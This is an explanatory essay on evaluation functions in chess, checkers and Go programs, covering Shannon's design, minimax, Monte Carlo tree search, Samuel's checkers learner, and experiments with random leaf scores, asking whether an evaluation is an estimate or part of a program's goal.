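# Evaluation functions in game-playing programs: estimates of a fixed objective, or goals?

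## How a chess program combines the rules, a search and an evaluation

A chess program usually has three parts. One part encodes the rules, including how the pieces move and when the game is over. A search looks ahead through possible continuations. An evaluation function (evaluation for short) scores a position without looking further ahead from it. The program needs one because the search can rarely reach the end of the game. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing around 1950 and also finds it in Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

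Programmers have often replaced a chess program's evaluation while leaving the rest of the program alone, usually to make it play better. This raises the question of whether they have also changed the program's goal. The rules define a win, a draw and a loss, and the evaluation seems to be only an estimate of which is coming. But the evaluation is also the number that the search maximises, so it looks much like a goal.

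### Exact and approximate evaluations

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began with the evaluation one would like to have. Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Suppose a function f(P) returned +1, −1 or 0 accordingly for any position P. A machine playing White could then try each legal move in turn, compute f for the position that results, and play a move with the highest value. One move of lookahead would be enough for perfect play. (The machine could not dawdle forever among won positions, either. Shannon's description of a position includes the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which the fifty-move drawing rule needs. So the game must end, and a player who always steps from one won position to another must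 end it by winning.)

Such a function exists for some games. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column; if every count is even, the player to move will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Engineers built a machine that plays Nim perfectly using this rule. Nobody knows a comparable formula for chess. A program could in principle compute f by playing out every continuation to the end and working backwards, but Shannon estimated that there are 10<sup>120</sup> continuations from the opening, based on about 30 legal moves in a typical position. At one continuation per microsecond, calculating the first move would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years.

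So a program has to make do with an approximation. Shannon's example, with Δ written for White's count minus Black's, was

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \ldots$$

The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for the numbers of a player's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are usually weak, and M is the number of the player's legal moves. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and regarded the whole list as generalisations from experience that can fail in particular positions.

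The 9 for a queen summarises what tends to happen to players who are a queen ahead, while the 200 for the king represents the rule that losing the king loses the game. Shannon wrote that he had "artificially included" checkmate in this way, and that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. The sum therefore combines a rule of the game with advice about good play.

An exact evaluation takes only three values, while the approximate one has a more or less continuous range. Shannon thought this range was appropriate because an extra queen gives a player an easy win and an extra pawn perhaps a very hard one, although the difference wouldn't matter to two players who never erred. Later handwritten evaluations were still weighted sums, but with more terms. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces code from the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish, a leading open-source program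 that has since adopted a neural network. The handwritten evaluation has terms for piece values, favourable squares, pawn structure, mobility, threats, space and king safety.

### Looking ahead: minimax

Shannon divided his program into ten routines. One makes a given move on the board. Six more list the moves of each type of piece, and another uses these to list every legal move in a position. Those eight routines are enough for a computer to play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves. The program's skill comes from the other two routines, one that computes the evaluation f(P) and a master routine that runs the search.

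The search tries each of White's moves, then each of Black's replies, and so on to a fixed depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). The positions where it stops are the leaves of the tree, and the program scores each one. It then passes the scores back up the tree by a rule called minimax. A position where Black is to move gets the lowest score among its successors, since Black will pick what is worst for White. A position where White is to move gets the highest. The program then plays the move from the current position that leads to the best score.

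Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on d2, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2, a rook on a8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Material is level and White is to move. White's queen can take Black's queen. It can also move to d8 with check. Black's only legal reply is to take it with the rook. White's rook then takes on d8 and gives checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. None of White's other first moves captures anything or forces mate so quickly.

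The program scores this tree using only the material terms of Shannon's formula, divided by 200, so that a queen is worth 0.045. A position where the rules end the game is a terminal state. Instead of evaluating it, the program assigns it a terminal payoff of +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw, and −1 if White has lost. Without the division, a queen would count 9 and checkmate only 1, so the program would choose winning a queen over giving checkmate.

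A search one ply deep looks only at the position after each white move. Taking the queen scores +0.045 and the sacrifice scores 0, so the program takes the queen. At three plies the capture still scores +0.045, because Black can reply by moving the g-pawn one square forward, after which White can neither capture anything more nor give mate. The sacrifice now leads to a terminal state and scores +1, so the program gives up its queen. Shannon foresaw this behaviour, writing that such a machine will sacrifice a queen for checkmate as long as the whole combination lies within its computing limits.

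Now change one part of the program at a time.

| Version of the program | Capture, 1 ply | Sacrifice, 1 ply | Capture, 3 plies | Sacrifice, 3 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material evaluation, payoff +1 for giving mate | +0.045 | 0 | +0.045 | +1 |
| Evaluation of zero for every position | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Material evaluation with its sign reversed | −0.045 | 0 | −0.045 | +1 |
| Material evaluation, payoff −1 for giving mate | +0.045 | 0 | +0.045 | −0.045 |
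| Material evaluation, no test for the end of the game | +0.045 | 0 | +0.045 | −0.02 |

At one ply the evaluation decides everything, because neither move ends the game. With zeros everywhere the moves tie, and with the sign reversed the queen capture drops from best to worst. At three plies all three evaluations lead to the same move. The program never calls the evaluation on the mating position, so no evaluation that keeps its scores strictly between −1 and +1 can talk it out of the mate. The last two rows keep the original evaluation and alter how the program treats mate, and there the three-ply choice goes back to the queen. (In the bottom row White's score is −0.02 because, with the sacrifice complete, White has a rook against a queen. By material alone the checkmate is a small disadvantage.)

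The evaluation still matters in a three-ply search. If the mate had been five plies away, the search would have stopped short of it and the evaluation would again have decided the move. In most positions of a real game, no terminal state is anywhere near. A queen and rook against a lone rook, with equal pawns, is an easy win, so both moves here lead to won positions and the exact evaluation would score both +1.

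The same position shows a weakness of stopping the search at a fixed depth. Suppose White takes the queen and Black replies by moving the h-pawn one square. White's queen can then take the pawn on g7. A three-ply search stops there and counts an extra pawn for White, though Black's king can capture the queen on the next move. Shannon concluded that a program should apply f(P) only in quiet positions, and he proposed following captures and checks further before scoring, as programs still do.

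Fixed-depth search also takes a lot of computation. Looking three moves ahead for each side requires about 10<sup>9</sup> evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at Shannon's optimistic figure of one microsecond per evaluation. The standard solution, alpha-beta search, skips any branch that cannot affect the result. If Black already has one reply that makes a white move worse than some alternative, the program need not look at Black's other replies. According to Plaat, alpha-beta can search a tree with a million leaves using as few as a thousand evaluations and still get the same score at the root.

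### Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly, putting more effort into moves that have done well so far. Each round has four steps. The program follows a path down the tree it has built, adds one new position at the end, plays the game out from there (with random moves, in the original versions) until the rules end it, and passes the result back up the path. Every position keeps a count of visits and a count of wins. On the way down, many programs choose the move j with the highest value of

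$$\frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where w<sub>j</sub> is the number of wins after that move, n<sub>j</sub> the number of visits to it, n the number of visits to the position before it, and C a constant that a programmer tunes. The square root favours moves that the program has hardly tried. If two moves have had one playout each, a win and a loss, then with C = 1 they score 1.83 and 0.83, and the next round goes through the winner. When time runs out the program plays the move with the most visits. A position's score is therefore an average over the games below it, where minimax would take the best or the worst. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compared the two in a program for the board game Go. After 128 simulated games, averaging undervalued a position by 3.3 points of Go score and taking the maximum overvalued it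 by 37; after 262,144 games both errors were below one point. In this plain form the method needs no evaluation at all, since every number in the tree comes from a finished game.

A value network is a neural network that serves as the evaluation. It learns from positions in games whose results are known, rather than from piece values set by programmers. Training adjusts its internal weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the result. This difference is smallest on average when the output is the average result. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the best output for positions of one kind that led to six wins, two draws and two losses is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained such a network for DeepMind's AlphaGo, which later beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.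 When they used every position of each game, the network memorised results, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program had played against itself, and the corresponding errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, and the search uses these to decide where to look first. AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games and picked the expert's move 57% of the time. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, learned from its own games alone, with one network producing both the move probabilities **p** and the value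 v. Training minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), so the first term moves v towards the actual result. The vector π records how often the search visited each move, so the second term moves the policy towards those frequencies. The last term keeps the weights θ small. This guidance let AlphaZero examine far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, about 80,000 a second compared with 70 million.

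The rules affect AlphaZero's play in two ways. They determine the result of each training game, z, which the value network learns to predict, and the program uses them during the search to detect when a simulated game is over and to score it. A programmer could change the rules in one of these places and forget to change them in the other.

### Four kinds of change

Shannon's formula combines several things that later notation separates. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) uses one symbol for whether a position is terminal, another for the payoff of a terminal position (1, 0 or −1), and a third for the learned evaluation of non-terminal positions. A programmer can change any of these without changing the others, and can also change what the evaluation is meant to estimate.

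If a programmer changes only the evaluation, for example by adjusting the piece values or replacing a formula with a neural network, the program still estimates the same quantity. The new evaluation may be more or less accurate, and faster or slower, but the same standard applies to both versions.

The estimand is the quantity an evaluation function estimates, and it is easy to leave unstated. Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* refers to "the chances of winning", which depend on who is playing. Abramson and Korf (1987), in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, criticized the literature of their day for vaguely describing evaluations as estimates of a position's "worth" or "strength". One school took the estimand to be the result under perfect play. Abramson and Korf proposed the average result if both sides moved at random from then on. The two can differ greatly. If White has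 ten moves, one of which wins immediately while the other nine lose, the position is worth +1 under perfect play and −0.8 under random play, and each value is correct for its own estimand.

Random play did well in tests as a basis for evaluating positions. In tic-tac-toe, choosing moves by the exact average result of random play produced about a sixth as many errors as a standard evaluation. In full-sized Othello, with no lookahead on either side, averages from sampled random games beat a handwritten evaluation by 48 games to 2. This is decent evidence that a program can estimate something as unusual as the average result of random play and still win, at least in these games and against fairly modest opposition. AlphaGo estimates a different quantity. Silver and colleagues would ideally have estimated the result under perfect play, but they trained the network to predict the result when AlphaGo's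 own policy network plays both sides.

A programmer can also change the terminal payoffs, for example by making a draw worth less than 0 or by counting the size of a win. The chess experiments in *Minibal* (2026) score finished games by summed piece values, scaled to lie between −1 and +1, so two games with the same winner can receive different scores. Cohen-Solal allows such richer scores, but has the search compare moves first by the ordinary result, as far as the search has established it, and only then by the richer score. A value network trained on the altered payoffs estimates a different quantity. If the programmer alters the payoffs in the search but keeps an old network, the network still predicts results on the old scale.

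Finally, programs differ in whether they check for terminal states. Without the check, the evaluation scores a checkmate like any other position, as in the bottom row of the table. Shannon's outline has no routine that tests for mate, and its routine for listing legal moves excludes any that would expose the king to capture. Both kings therefore stay on the board, and the king term, 200 ΔK, is always zero, even at checkmate. The term would affect the score only if the search continued past checkmate until a player took the king, or if the program counted a checkmated king as already lost.

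A program's objective is the ranking of final outcomes that its choices serve. Shannon's wording suggests that the objective is separate from the evaluation, since he called checkmate the "ultimate goal" of the game and said that changing the evaluation's coefficients changes the machine's "style". Yet in his printed formula, checkmate appears only as another coefficient. This leaves open whether the ranking is found in the terminal payoffs, the evaluation, or some combination of the two. It also leaves open whether a programmer who replaces only the evaluation changes which outcome the program pursues or just how successfully it pursues the same one.

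## How the sign of one term set the task of Samuel's checkers program

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that learned to play checkers. It followed Shannon's design but adjusted most of the weights in its scoring sum as it played. Samuel kept the weight of one term, the piece count, fixed because he regarded that term as part of what defined the program's task.

In checkers, a player wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move, usually by capturing all their pieces. Ordinary pieces, called men, move diagonally forwards. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backwards. A piece captures by jumping over an enemy piece, and a player who can capture must do so.

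The program looked at least three plies ahead, and further (up to 20) if captures were pending. It scored the leaf positions and passed the scores back by minimax. Samuel remarked that a program able to look far enough ahead would need to check only whether it was still in the game. His program usually couldn't look that far, so it checked whether it had gained pieces and, if not, whether it had a better position.

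A player's inability to move ends the game, so the program tested for it separately and left it out of the sum. The program announced a win when the search found one and conceded when the search found an unavoidable loss. The piece advantage came next. The experimenter fixed this term, which counted kings and men in the ratio three to two and favoured trades when the program was ahead. The remaining 16 terms covered such things as control of the centre and the number of available moves. The program picked them from a list of 38 and set their weights, including their signs.

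### Reversing the piece term

According to Samuel, reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term makes the program play "give-away" checkers, and learning can only make it better at giving pieces away. Suppose one move wins a man for nothing and another lets the opponent capture one of the program's men for nothing. If a man counts 2 and all else is equal, these moves score +2 and −2, and the program wins the man. With the sign reversed, they score −2 and +2, so the program offers its own man, and the rules require the opponent to take it.

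He concluded that the experimenter must fix the sign, which is "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". Yet in the same sentence he allows that a programmer who didn't know the sign could find it by running tests. These remarks are in some tension. A programmer who tests which sign wins more games is treating the piece advantage as a clue to the result, much like Shannon's 9 for a queen. But such a test needs a separate standard of success, the rule about who has won. The programmer can apply that rule from outside, but the learning procedure could treat the sign as a clue only if it had access to the rule too.

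If the experimenter reverses the sign of the piece term and leaves the test for the end of the game unchanged, the program gives away its men, but running out of them still counts as a loss. Once the search reaches that loss, the program will keep its last piece if it can, though a player of real give-away checkers would want to lose it. The chess program with reversed material values likewise still gave checkmate. Samuel printed no give-away games, so this account of how one would end is inferred from the program's design.

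### Scores that agree only with one another

For self-play the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta kept the same weights throughout. Alpha saved the score of its current position, made its move and waited for Beta's reply. It then searched from the new position and computed

$$\delta = V_{\text{search}}(s') - V(s),$$

where V(s) is the saved score of the earlier position and V<sub>search</sub>(s′) is the score that minimax passes back to the new one. A positive δ suggests that the earlier score was too low, so the terms that contributed positively to it deserve more weight. For each term the program kept a running measure of how well the sign of its contribution matched the sign of δ. The term with the strongest match got the largest weight, and the others got smaller weights in steps of powers of two. If the match was negative,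 the program reversed the sign of the term.

Sutton calls this the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method, in which a program corrects a prediction by comparing it with a later one. The formula for δ uses only two of the program's own scores and, unlike AlphaZero's training formula, does not include the game's result.

The later score deserves more trust because a search from a position usually judges it better than the evaluation alone. Samuel argued that a program whose scores agreed perfectly with its searches would in effect be looking ahead to the end of the game, but he admitted in a footnote that this argument contains a fallacy. The program might keep only terms that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. Every position would then get the same score, so δ would always be zero and the learning rule would change nothing. Scores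 that were accurate for give-away checkers would also agree with the program's searches if both sides played to lose their pieces.

The adjustable terms learn to predict changes in the fixed piece term. When Alpha wins a man, its score tends to rise, δ is positive, and the terms that were positive beforehand gain credit as signs of a coming gain. If the piece term is reversed, losing a man tends to raise the score, and the terms that were positive beforehand gain credit as signs of a coming loss. The adjustable terms therefore estimated something like the piece advantage a few moves later, with whichever sign the experimenter had given it. In ordinary checkers that is a good stand-in for the chance of winning, but the learning rule included no test of whether it was.

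Forcing the program to include the piece term did not strictly rule out the square-counting solution, although Samuel thought it did. The adjustable terms could add up to the negative of the piece term and cancel it. None of the terms he defines counts all the pieces, so exact cancellation seems far-fetched. Partial cancellation is easier to imagine, and it could leave scores that agree fairly well from move to move but are only loosely related to who wins.

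### What happened in training

Learning was erratic at first. Over 28 games of self-play, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. One of several causes Samuel found was that when Beta replied badly, Alpha's score rose and the learning rule wrongly credited whatever terms happened to be positive. After he made the rule respond less readily to such gains, and made other changes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, and the weights were much steadier.

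After 13 or 14 games of this second series, play had shown that many of the program's terms had started with the wrong sign. The program could correct those signs because they were estimates, and its games provided evidence about them. The procedure could not alter the piece term, so the program would never have corrected a wrong sign there, however many games it played. This contrast supports the phrase about "defining its task" better than the give-away remark does, since that remark rests on no reported games.

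The results of games did have some influence on learning. If Alpha won or was ahead when play stopped, Beta adopted its weights, though in the second series Alpha needed a majority of wins. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after a certain number of these, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel justified this drastic step by supposing that the learning had got stuck at a secondary peak, where any small change to the weights makes play worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. The weights may instead have drifted towards producing scores that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning. Zeroing a large weight would disrupt either condition, so we can't tell which one had occurred from the fact that it sometimes helped.

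In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel wrote that the earlier program's learning had soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on its inadequate handmade list of terms. He also counted slow learning and the assumption that the terms could simply be added together among the program's most glaring defects. He did not list the weak connection between the learning rule and the result of the game. He may have been right about the plateau, since even perfect feedback about wins and losses cannot make up for terms that leave out what matters in a position.

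Game results had only a weak influence on the learning. Samuel stopped unfinished games at 70 moves, and games in the first series averaged 68, so few can have ended much earlier. A "win" was therefore often a judgement about an unfinished position. Each game also produced only one result, while about 20 of its moves led to changes in the weights. A programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights for part of the second series, and the learning still looked stable.

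Game results could affect the weights in one other way. The program quadrupled its corrections when δ was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss. Presumably the search had reached the end of the game in some of these cases, in which case the separate test for a finished game did affect the weights. But neither the larger corrections nor the black marks could change the piece term. If an experimenter reversed the sign of that term without changing how games were judged, Alpha might collect black marks for getting better at give-away, and each time the program would zero some other weight.

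### The sense of direction

Samuel also tried a simpler kind of learning, in which the program stored positions from its games with the scores passed back to them. A later search that stopped at a stored position could use the stored score. If both searches were three plies deep, the later one had an effective depth of six plies, and storing its score could extend the depth further.

This created a difficulty in won endgames. Two kings against one is a win from practically every arrangement of the pieces. Once the program has stored these arrangements as wins, every move leads to a winning score, although perhaps only one makes progress. The program could move among won positions indefinitely without finishing the game. In Shannon's chess, the move count prevents this.

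Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly towards zero for each ply that the program passed it back. Suppose a win counts 100, a loss counts −100, and each ply moves a score 1 point towards zero. A win 3 plies away then scores 97 and a win 11 plies away scores 89, so the program takes the quicker win. Losses at the same distances score −97 and −89, so the program delays defeat as long as it can. Samuel called this a "sense of direction" and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it.

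Quick and slow wins count the same under the rules of checkers, so the program now had a preference that isn't in the rules. This preference is harmless as long as the total reduction is too small to push a win below a draw. Without the preference, a program that rates all won positions equally may never finish the game, a problem that returned decades later in programs built on neural networks. Despite its name, the adjustment doesn't determine which way the program plays. It shrinks positive and negative scores alike, so it would make a program with a reversed piece term give away its pieces sooner.

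The program that adjusted its weights got little help from the piece advantage in the same endgame. It usually won quickly once it was ahead in pieces, but after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner, where the lone king can move between two corner squares. The piece advantage doesn't change in such an ending until a capture, so if the capture lies beyond the search, that term does not distinguish progress from delay. The stored-position program, which had a sense of direction, could usually go on to win when it had extra pieces.

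### Learning give-away from the result

Give-away checkers has the same moves as ordinary checkers, but a player wins by losing every piece or having no legal move. Osman and Mańdziuk, in *TD-GAC*, trained programs to play it with 22 features based on Samuel's, including the piece advantage. They scored a finished game as +100 for a win, −100 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and kept the scores of all other positions between −99 and +99. They did not fix the weight of the piece advantage. Two of their ten learning programs started with every weight at zero and the others with random weights, so no one chose the sign of that term in advance.

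The programs still learned. Against 25 opponents with random weights, their share of the points rose from 50% to 64% in fewer than 200 games. After the first 10,000 games, they were scoring about 70% against random opponents they had not met in training. Here the payoffs for finished games determined which way to play, and the programs had to learn what the number of pieces was worth.

Osman and Mańdziuk warn that having fewer pieces is a poor guide to who is doing well at give-away checkers, because an opponent can easily force a player with a single king to capture every other piece on the board. A program like Samuel's with its piece term reversed would play toward such positions. Its task would be to lose pieces, which is different from winning at give-away checkers and can conflict with it.

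So the same feature can be an estimate or part of the objective, depending on how the program learns. When the program learns from the scores of finished games, the weight of the piece advantage is an estimate, and further play can correct a wrong sign. Samuel's program could recognise a finished game, but this barely affected how it learned to score earlier positions. The piece term guided that learning instead, so its sign acted as part of the program's objective in those positions.

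## Chess played with random numbers or zeros as the evaluation

Samuel's piece term gave his program a goal when its search couldn't reach the end of the game. A chess program can run without such a goal, like the version in the queen sacrifice example that scored every unfinished position zero. Beal and Smith (1994) found that a chess program with a random evaluation plays better the deeper it searches and easily beats a program that uses zeros, even though a random number carries no more information about a position than a zero does.

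### Two players that know only the rules

A program that searches three plies can find a mate in two, so it has an advantage over a player who picks moves at random, even if its evaluation is worthless. To remove this advantage, Beal and Smith had both players search every legal move to the same fixed depth and score finished games by the rules. The players differed only in how they scored leaves where the game was not over. Lookahead-random gave each of these leaves a random number, while lookahead-zero gave them all zero. This usually left lookahead-zero with tied moves, and it chose among them at random.

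Stalemate counted as a draw, and so did four endings with very little material (two bare kings, or a bare king against a king with a bishop, a knight or two knights). The experimenters ignored the fifty-move rule and draws by repetition. They stopped any game that reached 200 moves and awarded it to the side with more material. Fewer than 5% of the games at two plies or deeper lasted that long, and in most of those one side was ahead by the equivalent of five pawns or more.

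Smith (2000), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, reprints the paper with the full results:

| Depth in plies | Games | Won by lookahead-random | Won by lookahead-zero | Drawn | Score of lookahead-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 222 | 239 | 539 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 389 | 288 | 323 | 55.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 331 | 106 | 563 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 953 | 32 | 15 | 96.1% |
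| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At one ply the two players are equivalent, because each move leads to a single leaf and so gets one random number. By five plies, lookahead-random won every game.

Later accounts are unclear about who beat whom. Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes lookahead-zero, then reports that a five-ply search was enough to win "all of 100 games versus a random player", so a reader could easily think lookahead-zero won. In the paper as Smith reprints it, lookahead-random beat lookahead-zero in a 200-game match at that depth. The paper reports no match against a player that picks moves without searching.

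In two further experiments, one program added random numbers to a material count and its opponent used the material count alone. The first program's evaluation could be, for example, 1,000 times the material balance plus a random number from 0 to 999, so the random number only decided between positions with equal material. At five plies, the program with random numbers scored 63.7% over 600 games. When both programs also followed captures to their end before counting material, it scored 97.0% over 200 games.

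The lower figure is odd, because the same addition had scored 82.2% at four plies. Beal and Smith attributed this to the large swings in a material count taken at a fixed depth, which a search of captures largely removes. They suggested that programmers compare any new evaluation term with a small random number rather than with no added term, since a term of marginal value might do no better than the random number.

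### Why random scores favour having more moves

This happens because minimax takes the largest or smallest of a set of random numbers. If a program draws n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest is n/(n + 1) on average and the smallest is 1/(n + 1). The score therefore tends to be higher when the player, who picks the largest, has more numbers to choose from, and lower when the opponent, who picks the smallest, has more.

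Suppose White must choose between moves A and B, and the search can't reach the end of the game. Move A leaves Black 2 legal replies and move B leaves 8. A two-ply search draws ten random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each reply. Black's best reply gives A the smaller of 2 numbers, about 0.33 on average, and gives B the smallest of 8, about 0.11. White picks B only if the smallest of all ten numbers is one of the two behind A, which happens 2 times in 10. So the program plays A 80% of the time, although nobody programmed it to restrict its opponent. A one-ply search, or a search of any depth with zeros at the leaves, would choose each move half the time.

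With a third ply, the number of moves White has on its next turn also affects the choice. If moves A and B each allowed only one reply, and White then had 30 moves after A and 10 after B, the largest of the 40 random numbers would come from a position reached through A three times out of four.

In chess, mobility is the number of moves available to a player, and it tends to be higher in good positions. A side with more pieces usually has more moves, and a player in check has few. Shannon included mobility in his evaluation with a small weight. According to Beal and Smith, minimax with random numbers as the evaluation plays better than chance because winning positions tend to offer more moves, and more winning moves, than losing ones. They expected this to hold in most games but granted that one could find exceptions. Give-away checkers may be one, since a player can win by running out of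 moves.

Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, pointed out that the number of moves in Go is roughly the number of empty points, which is the same for both players and shrinks steadily as the game goes on, so random scores at the leaves might give no benefit on their own. He expected a benefit if the evaluation also counted captured stones, but he had not tried it. He also noted that an evaluation that counts moves measures mobility only where the search stops, while random scores reflect the choices available at every level of the tree. He thought random numbers might even do better than counting moves in very deep searches.

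### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner (2001), in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*, work out when this preference for mobility must appear. They say that one white move dominates another if, at every later level of the search, it leaves Black with no more choices and White with no fewer. They prove that a dominating move is at least as likely to receive the top score as the move it dominates, and strictly more likely if the number of choices differs at any of these levels.

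In one of their examples, move A gives Black 2 replies, each leaving White 3 moves, while move B gives Black 3 replies, each leaving White 2. Both moves have six leaves, so a simple count of final positions would not separate them. With scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1, White's best follow-up scores above x with probability 1 − x³ if there are three to choose from. This must happen after both of Black's replies, so

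$$P(A > x) = (1-x^3)^2, \qquad P(B > x) = (1-x^2)^3.$$

Move A has a 77% chance of scoring above 0.5, and move B has a 42% chance. Integrating over all possible scores shows that the program chooses A about 75% of the time.

The proof assumes that the search covers every move to a fixed depth and that the leaf scores are independent and uniformly distributed. It also assumes that all positions at the same depth below a given move have the same number of legal moves, which is only roughly true of real games. Finally, it assumes that terminal states get random scores too, unlike in the chess experiments. The proof therefore shows that the preference for mobility does not depend on recognising mate.

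The theorem concerns which move the program is likely to choose, and calling that move good requires a separate assumption. Levene and Fenner assume that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choices and the less it restricts one's own. They cite an analysis of grandmaster games in which mobility and winning were strongly correlated. To show that a deeper search wins more often, they need stronger assumptions. Every move must be either good or bad, good and bad moves must differ enough in mobility at the deeper levels, the search must deepen by at least two plies, and the range of random numbers must be large enough. These conditions are sufficient for the result, but chess can meet them only approximately.

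Often neither move dominates. If move B in the example allows only one reply instead of three, B restricts Black more and A leaves White more choice. The program then favours A if the random scores can take only two values, and B if they can take three or more. So the relative weight that random leaf scores give the two kinds of mobility can depend on an incidental detail, the number of different values the programmer allows.

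### Games in which deeper search makes choices worse

Around 1980, several researchers tried to explain why minimax search helps programs with imperfect evaluations, but in their models it did harm. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) recounts Nau's proof that this happens in an infinite class of game trees. Nau also described a game in which deeper search with a reasonable evaluation led to worse play. Researchers call such trees pathological. In the cases that Levene and Fenner summarise, the chance of choosing a correct move falls towards that of a random choice as the search deepens.

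Beal had obtained a similar result from a simple model. In it, every position has b moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. The evaluation misjudges each position with a small probability p, independently of the others. A position is lost only if all its moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so if the same share k of positions is lost at every level, k = (1 − k)<sup>b</sup>.

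Now consider a search one ply deep. A lost position looks won if the evaluation is wrong about any of the b positions that follow it, so the chance of error is about bp. A won position with a single winning move looks lost if the evaluation misjudges the result of that move, which has probability p. With two or more winning moves, it would take two simultaneous mistakes to hide the win, and these are rare enough to ignore. Averaging over all positions gives

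$$p' \approx \frac{bk}{1-k}\,p.$$

The coefficient of p is 1.24 with 2 moves per position and 2.82 with 40. With 40 moves, two extra plies therefore multiply the error rate by about 8, as long as errors remain rare. This does not match chess, where deeper search had long improved play.

Beal's later model changed the assumption that values are independent across the tree. In real games, the positions a player can reach in one move often have the same value. A player who is a rook ahead may have thirty winning moves, and after a blunder every move may lose. Beal checked this in the ending of king and pawn against king, where computers have determined the value of every position. With the pawn on a rook's file, all the next positions had the same value in 86% of cases, compared with about 25% if the values had been independent.

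This clustering reduces the share of won positions that have exactly one winning move, where one mistake can hide the win. In the model, searching two plies deeper multiplies the error rate by b times that share, so deeper search helps when the share is below 1/b. With b = 40 moves per position, the threshold is 2.5%, while the original model implies a share of about 20%. Schrüfer derived the same kind of condition in a related model, which Levene and Fenner describe.

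The chess experiments are consistent with the pathological models because the two results depend on different features of the tree. Nau's and Beal's models give every position the same number of moves. Random leaf values would have no effect at any depth in such a tree, since no move could offer more mobility than another. They improve play only in an uneven tree where mobility correlates with winning. Pathology arises when an evaluation starts out fairly accurate, its errors are independent, and too many won positions depend on a single move. Levene and Fenner suspect that the uniformity of the trees is one cause of pathology. They cite Michon's result that trees with a randomly varying number of moves are not pathological under otherwise similar assumptions.

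### What remains of the pursuit of a win

A program that scores every leaf as zero rates strong and hopeless positions the same until its search reaches a finished game. Random leaf scores add a preference for mobility in those earlier positions. Both players in the experiment could detect mates equally far ahead, so the 200–0 result at five plies is due to the random numbers.

The experiment doesn't measure how much mate detection contributes. Measuring that would require a match between lookahead-zero and a blind mover, or a random-leaf player that cannot recognise mate. Robert Hyatt, the author of the chess program Crafty, guessed in the forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team* that such a random-leaf player might win one game in ten million. He argued that near the end of a game, some checks force mate and others only waste time, but both restrict the opponent's moves. The figure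 is only a guess, but the argument is sound. Mobility helps a program reach positions where mate is close, and without mate detection nothing would direct the program to finish the game. The two contributions depend on each other, so we can't assign each a percentage of the wins.

Beating lookahead-zero is also a low standard. In the same thread, where Daniel Shawul discussed tests of random evaluations with Rasjid and Mangar, he reported that a random-leaf version of the program Scorpio had scored 2% over 300 games against TSCP, a simple chess program. It gave away material freely, and Shawul attributed its few wins to mates TSCP had missed. Hyatt reported much stronger play from Crafty's weakest setting, which he put at about 1800 Elo, the level of a decent club player. But Shawul objected that Hyatt had described this setting as keeping 1% of the normal evaluation. Even that small share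 could matter a great deal, because the program could then detect that it was losing a queen.

The preference for mobility also does not depend on the terminal payoffs. Suppose a programmer reversed the payoffs, so that being checkmated counted as +1 and giving checkmate as −1, but left the random leaf scores unchanged. The program would try to get itself mated whenever its search reached the end of the game. In all other positions it would still tend to keep its own options open and restrict its opponent's, because that tendency comes from the random scores. This habit helps a program win ordinary chess, so it would often work against the new payoffs.

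## Stockfish's change from a handwritten to a neural evaluation

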